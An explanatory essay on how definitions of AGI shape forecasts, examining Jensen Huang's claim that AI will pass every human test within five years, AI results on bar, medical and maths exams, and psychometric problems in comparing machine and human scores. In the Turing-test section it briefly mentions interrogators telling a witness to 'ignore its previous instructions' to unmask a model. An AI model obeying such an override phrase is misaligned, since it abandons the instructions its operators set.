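# Would passing every human test show that AGI has arrived? How definitions of AGI shape forecasts

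## Huang's claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth and level of human thinking. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or finding flaws in factory parts. DeepMind (now part of Google) and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, have had AGI as their goal from the start, but researchers have never agreed on exactly what would count. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, lists some of the open questions: which tasks a machine has to manage, and whether it has to match an average person, the people with the highest IQs or the best expert in each field. Any forecast of when AGI will arrive, and any law that mentions AGI, depends on how these questions are answered. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial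 General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that nobody could write one regulation to fit all the definitions.

### What Huang said at Stanford

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on. On 1 March 2024, at the economic summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he answered a question about how long it would take to create computers that can think like humans. Nellis (2024) reported his answer for Reuters in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*. Huang said that it largely depends on how one defines the goal, and that AGI will arrive soon if the goal is to pass human tests. He imagined giving the computer science industry a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine", and guessed that "in five years time, we'll do well on every single one".

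The institute's own account, SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, words the same forecast slightly differently, saying that AI may need only five years to pass all the tests that people take. It also gives matching examples. AI could already pass bar exams for lawyers but still struggled with specialised medical exams (the Reuters report names gastroenterology), which Huang expected it to pass within the five years.

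Huang also said that AGI could be much further off under other definitions, because scientists still don't agree on how the human mind works. That makes it "hard to achieve as an engineer", he said, since engineers need defined goals. For true AGI, "you need to know what the definition of success is." He wasn't sure whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind.

Huang is right about the disagreement. People who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying ability, the "g factor", which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that such tests only capture the values and conditions of their time. In the same article, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or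 in people. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

It is less clear that this disagreement puts AGI far off. It matters directly only to someone whose definition of AGI mentions how minds work. If nobody has defined a goal, the date of reaching it is uncertain and could be late or early. Engineers may build something before anyone can describe it properly.

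Several editors left the condition out of their headlines. BusinessLIVE (2024), a South African news site, ran the Reuters story under a headline about computers thinking like humans in five years, and PYMNTS headlined its article *Nvidia CEO* with the claim that AGI could be five years away. Both articles included the "if" in their text.

Less than three weeks later, Huang gave much the same answer at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, and put the condition first: "If we specified AGI to be something very specific, a set of tests", in the wording of VCPost's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Believes Human-Level AI Could Arrive in 5 Years* (2024). His examples, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable*, included maths, reading comprehension, logic, economics, pre-medical and bar exams, and the SAT and GMAT, which American colleges and business schools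 use for admissions. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence will*, he would not predict when, or whether, a machine that reasons like a human would come. TechCrunch noted that Huang often finds himself misquoted on this subject. Slashdot reposted the TechCrunch article as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says AGI Is 5 Years Away*, a title that omits the condition.

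Huang's standard for success changed between these versions of the claim. At Stanford it was to "do well", which the institute's account changes to "pass". At GTC it was to do very well, or maybe 8% better than most people. These standards can differ greatly. Examiners set a pass mark at the level they think a new lawyer or doctor needs, whereas "better than most people" depends on which people. Outscoring most people on a bar exam is easy, because most have never studied law and would fail, but outscoring most law graduates is much harder.

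### The claim as an argument

The reasoning that the headlines credited to Huang has three steps:

1. AI will pass every human test by about 2029.
2. Whatever passes every human test is AGI.
3. So AGI arrives by about 2029.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The first line is a forecast, and exam results should more or less decide it by the spring of 2029. But they can't confirm or refute the second line, because it is a definition. People can judge a definition by asking whether it picks out the thing they wanted a word for, and whether it leads to verdicts that nobody would accept.

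People can accept Huang's definition of AGI without accepting his forecast, and vice versa. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine that gets a certain score can't necessarily do what a person with a similar score could do. This is a reason to doubt the definition, but someone who agrees with her can still expect AI to pass every exam by 2029 and just not call the result AGI. A doctor, on the other hand, might think that a machine able to pass every exam, in medicine and everything else, would be AGI, but that five years is far too short a time to build one.

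Huang offered his forecast as a guess, and he assumed the definition of AGI only to see what would follow from it. Headlines reported that assumption as his belief.

The argument also requires "every human test" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the written exams that Huang listed at GTC, the forecast is fairly modest, but the definition looks weak because people do a great deal that no written exam covers. If it means every test anyone can imagine, as at Stanford, the definition is hard to reject, but the forecast is much bolder. It would then cover the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The argument is most tempting to a reader who applies the first meaning to the forecast and the second to the definition.

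It also matters whether one system or many take the tests. Huang began with "an AI" and ended with "we", meaning the computer science industry. The industry could do well on every test by building a separate program for each, which would make the forecast true as Huang phrased it. But those programs would still be a collection of narrow systems, like a calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic and which nobody considers AGI. The definition is appealing only if a single system has to pass every test.

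Rejecting the test-based definition doesn't always lead to a later forecast, either. Huang himself has since said that AGI is already here. He said so in March 2026, when the measure was building a billion-dollar company, and again that September (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

### Where the term came from

The people who first wrote about AGI said little about exams. The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future weapons and the danger of an arms race. Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, meant AI that matches or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples range from organising a mine to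 planning a battle. Such systems didn't have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book about machines with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalls emailing friends for suggestions and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel felt that it lacked pizazz but took it as the best on offer. Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* lists the link to the g factor among the term's strengths and the word "general" among its weaknesses, since no real system will ever be equally good at everything.

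The term "AGI" caught on partly because of a disagreement within the field. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for machines that master one game at a time. Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to the original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research then, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's work, and points out that some of the "narrow" projects later helped advance the whole field.

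*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes in full a definition from Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Under this definition, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. A bar exam is a poor test of the last condition because its subjects and format are public years ahead, so a developer can prepare a system for them. The definition doesn't specify how much self-understanding or self-control is reasonable, but its central requirement is the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems, which the test-passing definition omits.

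Later definitions also required less physical ability. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI narrowed as a result, first to mental tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Huang's list of exams comes from this later period.

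### Four families of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of four families, though some mix them.

Under a behavioural definition, whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do, regardless of how it works internally. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, take this approach. They list ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system's performance in each with that of a sample of adults.

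On an architectural definition, the system must also have certain inner parts or processes, often modelled on the human mind. If two machines had identical scores on every test, only one of them might qualify as AGI because it has, say, a working model of itself that the other lacks.

Under a learning-based definition, a system is judged by how efficiently it learns skills it was not prepared for. The machine learning researcher François Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles on this idea. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case.

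Economic definitions of AGI are based on the paid work a system does, the money it earns or the jobs it automates. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Huang's "if" defines AGI as whatever does well on all tests given to humans. This test-passing definition, as it is called here, is a narrow type of behavioural definition.

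A well-read lawyer who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury can still pass the bar exam and might do well on many other exams, so a test-passing definition would miss the injury almost entirely. Under a learning-based definition, the injury would nearly disqualify the lawyer, who forgets by the next day anything learned today but might still solve a new five-minute puzzle. An economic definition would give a mixed result, because the lawyer could check a contract in one sitting but could not carry a case for six months. Under an architectural definition, the result depends on whether the ability to form new memories is a required part. Requiring it would imply that the lawyer no longer has a human mind, which few people would say.

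A broader behavioural definition would also reveal the problem. The ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory, and the lawyer would score very low on parts of both. So someone who thinks exams measure too little can first ask for a wider range of behaviour, which may be enough without examining the machine's internal workings.

Huang's five years run until March 2029, and more than half of that time has passed. Judging his claim requires knowing which human tests AI now passes and which it still fails. Even if AI passed them all, people could still disagree about how to define AGI. They could also disagree about whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, and whether behaviour alone can establish that a system is intelligent. If we also have to know how the system works, we need to decide what to look for. Other tests might measure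 AGI better than exams written for people. So might measures of money and jobs, which some company leaders have had in mind when they declared AGI near or achieved. Forecasters also need to know how many years the predicted date moves when only the definition changes.

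## Which human tests AI passes now

At Stanford, Huang said that AI could pass the bar exam but had trouble with specialised medicine. Both examples match results from 2023, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-4.

### The bar exam

Law graduates in many American states take the Uniform Bar Exam to qualify as lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. A group led by Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, gave the exam to GPT-4, which scored 297. According to Fast Company Middle East, states set their pass marks between 260 and 272, so GPT-4 would have passed in every state that uses the exam.

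OpenAI also said that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to trace that figure. The exam's publisher doesn't release percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source. On an old chart for the Illinois bar exam, a score of 300 reaches the 90th percentile, but only for the February sitting. Most February test-takers are retaking the exam after failing in July, and their median score is about 264, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez therefore also estimated GPT-4's rank against other groups.

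| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | no estimate |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its rank falls because each group has fewer weak candidates than the one above it. The last group, which includes only people who passed, is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with working lawyers. In that group, GPT-4 is about average overall but near the bottom on essays.

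The evidence that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is much stronger than the evidence for its reported percentile rank. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but found problems with the grading of the essays, which OpenAI reported as 140. Even if the essay score were 26 points too high, the total would fall from 298 to 272, which is still a pass in the strictest state.

In 2023, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but did worse on some school exams. On the Advanced Placement English literature exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. This was no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

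### Medical exams

ChatGPT narrowly failed the American College of Gastroenterology's self-assessment tests, which have a pass mark of 70%. Researchers at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research in New York gave it 455 multiple-choice questions from the tests. ChatGPT-3 scored 65.1% and ChatGPT-4 scored 62.4% (HealthDay, 2023), about 23 and 35 questions short. The newer version did slightly worse, but a gap of a dozen questions could easily be chance. ChatGPT had already passed the general licensing exam for American doctors, according to the Feinstein Institutes' *ChatGPT flunks American College of Gastroenterology exams*, so the specialist material caused the trouble.

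Surgery was harder still for ChatGPT, which scored only 35.8% on the first section of the fellowship exam that UK orthopaedic surgeons take near the end of their training. The review article *ChatGPT in orthopedics* notes that this was well below both the pass mark and the average for human candidates at every level of training.

GPT-4 did much better on questions for new doctors when it could choose from a list of answers. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, published in 2025, reports that it answered 168 of 191 questions correctly (88%) with the list and 130 (68%) without it. It did worst on questions about how to manage a patient's condition, where it got 51% right without the list. A candidate may well pass a multiple-choice exam with knowledge that would not be enough to pass without the list.

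OpenAI has replaced all these models and now publishes different kinds of results. OpenAI's launch page for a September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on dozens of tests, but none from a bar exam, a medical board or a school exam. The closest to a medical exam is HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%. That isn't a licensing exam, and another AI model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers. Today's models would very probably pass the gastroenterology test, but the evidence for this is mostly their results on harder tests.

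### Tests harder than any exam people sit

AI has gone well beyond school mathematics. Four academics at UC San Diego argued in Nature that current models already perform at gold-medal level in an olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Erika Johnson summarises their essay for the university without naming a contest, score or grader, but results on research-level problems are now stronger evidence.

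The best-known set of such problems is FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI built from original questions by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A model taking the test can run code while it works. It submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks that answer.

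The benchmark itself had serious faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88% months later. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. Later that month it solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

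OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some of the problems, so its models' training data may include test questions, a problem called contamination. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 still scored 87.8%.

Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody had solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 questions from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There is no human score for comparison, because a question was removed from the list if a person answered it.

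Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Experts around the world wrote its 2,500 questions after models began to score over 90% on older tests. Each question has a single checkable answer that a quick internet search won't find, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. OpenAI reports that, with tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Scores also depend on how the exam is run. Claude Fable 5 got 63.8% in OpenAI's table but 55.5% when Artificial Analysis ran the exam.

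Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a related test of reasoning and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

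A score of 65% on Humanity's Last Exam is more impressive than the same mark at school, because the questions come from so many specialties that almost certainly no single person could get close to it unaided. Nobody has to pass this exam or FrontierMath to enter a profession, so Huang's forecast doesn't strictly require AI to do well on either.

Success on harder problems is indirect evidence that a model can pass easier tests in the same subject. A model that can solve research problems in mathematics, for example, should have no trouble with the maths on the SAT. The inference is weaker from one subject to another, as GPT-4's bar and literature results show, so it is less secure for gastroenterology than for maths.

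### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator then has to say which one is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Interrogators held both conversations at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games, and the median game had only eight messages.

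For some games, Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators then chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the instructions didn't include a character and only told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human, the figure fell to 36%. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they could spot a weak program and weren't just guessing.

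Most interrogators didn't question the other side very hard, though. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or used a standard trick, such as telling the other side to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this.

Ignorance was one of the more reliable clues, because a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually the human. So to pass, a model has to hide much of the knowledge it uses to pass a bar exam. Longer conversations with expert interrogators would be a harder test, and we can't infer from GPT-4.5's 73% how a model would do in them.

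### Oral exams, practical exams and tests for children

Huang's GTC examples were all written exams, but people take many other kinds of test. Oral exams are the easiest of these to give to a machine, because a system that can listen and speak wouldn't need a body to take a spoken language exam or defend a thesis.

A language model can answer the theory questions on a driving test but can't take the road test by itself, because that requires a body or at least a car. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists crash-rate comparisons between Waymo's self-driving cars and human drivers among the existing benchmarks. But the software that drives those cars can't take the bar exam, so its driving counts towards the forecast only if separate systems may take separate tests. AGI Society's assessment of GPT-6 Astra follows the stricter rule of judging each system separately, and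 treats a proof by another OpenAI model as evidence about that other model.

Doctors and nurses also take clinical exams that may require them to feel a patient's abdomen, listen to a chest or stitch a wound. A chatbot could ask the patient questions and suggest a diagnosis, but it couldn't do these physical tasks without hands.

Language models are starting to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early test of how well models understand, plan and act in the physical world. Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) has also let models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. A clinical exam would be much harder, because the robot would have to touch a real patient without causing harm.

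A current model would easily pass a spelling or arithmetic test for ten-year-olds. Checks for younger children often involve physical tasks that a chatbot can't attempt, such as stacking blocks, copying a shape with a pencil or hopping on one foot. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so they are closer to a child's experience of a new toy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software that connects the model to the game.

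The four San Diego academics point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. He would have failed a road test and a surgical practical, which is a good reason to leave physical tests out of a definition of intelligence. But the definition then becomes "every human test that doesn't need a body", and someone has to decide which tests those are. A clinical exam, for example, mixes judgement with touch, and an examiner can't easily mark one without the other.

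### The forecast in December 2026

Huang's five-year forecast has two years and three months left. If he meant written exams like those he listed at GTC, it has probably already come true. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, and much stronger models have since solved nearly all of a set of research-level maths problems. The evidence is weakest for specialised medicine, because the published failures come from early versions of ChatGPT. Giving the same 455 gastroenterology questions to a current model would cost little, and a clear failure would be surprising.

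If he meant every test that anyone can imagine, the forecast has not come true yet. It still could by March 2029, but that would take robots that can drive, examine patients and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, all reliably enough to satisfy a human examiner. A single failure would refute the forecast, so it is more likely than not to turn out wrong. But scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from under 10% to nearly 98% within a year, which is a reason not to be too confident that it will.

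## What a test score shows about a machine

A bar exam covers a small part of the law and almost none of a lawyer's daily work. States still rely on it to license lawyers, and this works reasonably well. We need to know why it works for people before we can judge what a passing score shows about a machine.

### Why exams work for people

An exam tests only a sample of what a candidate needs to know. A lawyer needs to know thousands of rules, but the multiple-choice half of the Uniform Bar Exam has only 200 questions. If the examiners choose them fairly and keep them secret, a candidate who answers 70% correctly could probably answer about 70% of all the questions that might have come up. As in an opinion poll of 200 people, the error is usually no more than about six points either way.

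Examiners also assume that people who pass have skills the exam doesn't test. The bar exam, for example, doesn't require candidates to negotiate a settlement. But people learn law through years of reading, arguing and remembering, and those who do this well usually pick up much of what the exam leaves out.

The same pattern holds for mental tests in general. A correlation measures its strength on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score doesn't help to predict the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists disagree about why the scores correlate, but examiners can rely on the correlation without knowing the cause.

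Test makers try out their questions on a sample of people, drop the questions that fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and work out what each score means for that group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that these results hold only for the group sampled, which is why nobody uses the SAT to assess young children.

Each of these steps can fail for a machine. The questions are no longer a fair sample if the machine saw them in training. A machine can learn the law from text without learning to deal with clients. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but did badly on a high-school literature exam, which would be an unusual combination in a person. The test makers also had no machines in their sample. Sühr and colleagues compare the situation to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the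 robot was dead.

Examiners also leave out skills that nearly every candidate has, because testing them wouldn't help distinguish between candidates. No bar exam tests whether candidates can avoid making up court cases, for example. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. When a machine passes an exam, we therefore learn little about whether it has a habit that examiners never had much reason to look for.

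### The same mark with different abilities

Suppose that a job consists of 110 tasks and the exam tests ten of them. Half of the people who take the exam have studied and can do any given task with a probability of 90%. The other half haven't studied and can do it with a probability of 30%. Each machine can do any given task with a probability of 60%, independently of whether it can do the others. People and machines both average 60% on every task, so their average scores would look the same.

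A woman and a machine each get nine out of ten tasks right on an exam. Someone who studied has a 39% chance of getting exactly nine, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for someone who didn't. The woman therefore almost certainly studied, and we should expect her to manage about 90 of the other 100 tasks. We should still expect the machine to manage 60, as we did before the exam, because being good at the ten tasks that came up is no evidence that it is good at the rest.

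The gap of 30 tasks exists entirely because skills are correlated in the people but not in the machines. Researchers call a system's profile jagged if its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. The more jagged the profile, the less we can infer from a few tested tasks about the others.

### Measurement invariance

Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has a condition for comparing scores across groups. A test has measurement invariance between people and machines if a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score:

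P(score | ability, machine) = P(score | ability, person)

The vertical bar means "given", and the equation has to hold for every score and every level of ability.

Suppose a developer trains a machine on the ten tasks in the exam. It can do all of them but only 30 of the other 100, so its ability is 40 tasks out of 110. Its chance of a perfect score is 100%. A person who can do 40 of the 110 tasks gets a perfect score only if all ten exam tasks are among those 40, and the chance of that is about 1 in 55,000. The two sides of the equation are therefore very different, and anyone who reads the machine's ten out of ten as a human score will badly overrate the machine.

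Invariance is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. The machines with unrelated skills meet this condition, because a person and a machine that can each do 66 of the 110 tasks have the same chance of getting nine right. But nearly all of those machines can do about 66 tasks, so a score of nine is mostly luck for them, while for people it is a sign of having studied.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate it from the answers. A simple model for each question is:

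score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α (alpha) reflects how easy the question is, and λ (lambda) reflects how closely the answers track ability. Researchers estimate both numbers separately for people and machines. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, they reject the strong form of invariance. The same problem can affect a single question, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) mentions a well-known human case in which translating an aptitude test makes some questions harder or their subjects less familiar.

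There is clear evidence that a personality questionnaire can fail when language models take it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models took the BFI-2, which measures five traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 points on the questionnaire's scale. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits as people's answers do. A habit of agreeing should matter less on exams, because their questions have right answers.

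According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models can largely reproduce how questions rank in difficulty for people, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests. On 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. If questions that most students get wrong are easy for a model, the same total score can reflect quite different knowledge in the model and in a student.

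A proper check would also need a representative sample of machines, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Sühr and colleagues cite a leaderboard of about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. A company that wants to know about one new model can't assume it resembles the rest.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this matters because people care whether a system can do maths, rather than how it does on a particular set of problems. They may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

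*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, which means evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Evidence may exist for some of the others, but users would have to find it themselves.

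Even the number of questions in each subject can change what a score means. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on law, but as Sühr and colleagues say, it would be absurd to claim that this had made the model more intelligent in general.

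Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. One test of social bias ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject.

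The benchmarks may still be sound, since reasoning and knowledge may really improve together in models, as they tend to do in people. But if they do, a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, because the score might come from knowledge or skill with the format.

### Contamination, training to the test and rewording

If a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them, the model is contaminated, and it may recall an answer that a person would have to work out. An examiner would disqualify a student who had seen the exam in advance, but a model's developers may not know that it was trained on the questions. Old exam papers and discussions of their answers are all over the internet.

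Contamination may change the level of scores more than the order of models. Zhu tested this on an index of AI prices built from benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar pattern in older research on image recognition. When researchers rebuilt two famous test sets with new pictures, the models kept their order, but their accuracy changed a lot.

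This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, because the better one will probably still score higher. It is less reassuring for judging Huang's claim, because whether a machine passes a human exam depends on its actual score, and a few points can decide the result.

Contamination can't explain every result. If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have copied the answer. That is a strong reason to trust results on open research problems, but it doesn't show how much of a model's bar exam score comes from memory.

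A developer can also prepare a model for a test by training it on large numbers of similar questions, without using any from the test itself. People prepare this way too, on cramming courses. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, note that practice raises people's scores on intelligence tests by a limited amount, and they doubt that the same limit holds for machines. Giving every model the same extra training on the test task makes the models easier to compare with one another, but not with people, because nobody can put a person through the same training.

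Rewording a test question can help to show whether a test-taker understands it or has memorized the answer. Someone who knows how to solve an arithmetic problem can still solve it if the name in it changes from Anna to Peter. Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which changes this small, or a paraphrase, drastically shifted models' scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* also cites a 2025 study in which translating a questionnaire item moved models' scores by 5% to 20%.

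The format of a question also matters. GPT-4 did much worse on the British medical questions without a list of answers. People also do worse without a list, so part of that drop is normal, but only a group of doctors answering both versions could show how much. Today's models are much stronger than the ones tested here, and their scores may well vary less when questions are changed. Developers could easily check this by publishing scores on the original and reworded versions of each exam.

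### Models' scores correlate too

Unlike the machines in the example above, real models have related skills. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, including school maths, medical knowledge and reading comprehension. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. A single general factor, which is a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

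Later studies, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found the same pattern in newer models. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each reasoning-length setting of a model as a separate model.

| Source | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variation on one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
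| Human samples, for comparison | none | varies | 0.45 to 0.50 | 40% to 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps and tools. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of these four from their average score on the other 11. That average explained about 77% of the variation in scores. So among models, a good score on one kind of test is strong evidence of a good score on another, even when the second is closer to real work.

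The tests may correlate strongly partly because they are so reliable. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, and none covered spatial ability, an important part of human intelligence tests.

Scores on different tests also correlate because some models are bigger or newer than others. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models do better than older ones on nearly every test, which makes scores on any two tests correlate. Krakauer adds that models share much of their training data and that companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

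Researchers can adjust for this, much as psychologists adjust for a child's age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of model size in a different set of results, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's own data, the general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests have in common, and 59.6% after adjusting for release date, but the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero. The correlations are therefore partly due to general progress, but what remains is still about as strong as in people.

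Krakauer also found signs that the general factor was weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. I put little weight on this decline because the second group contained just four models, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has a dominant general factor.

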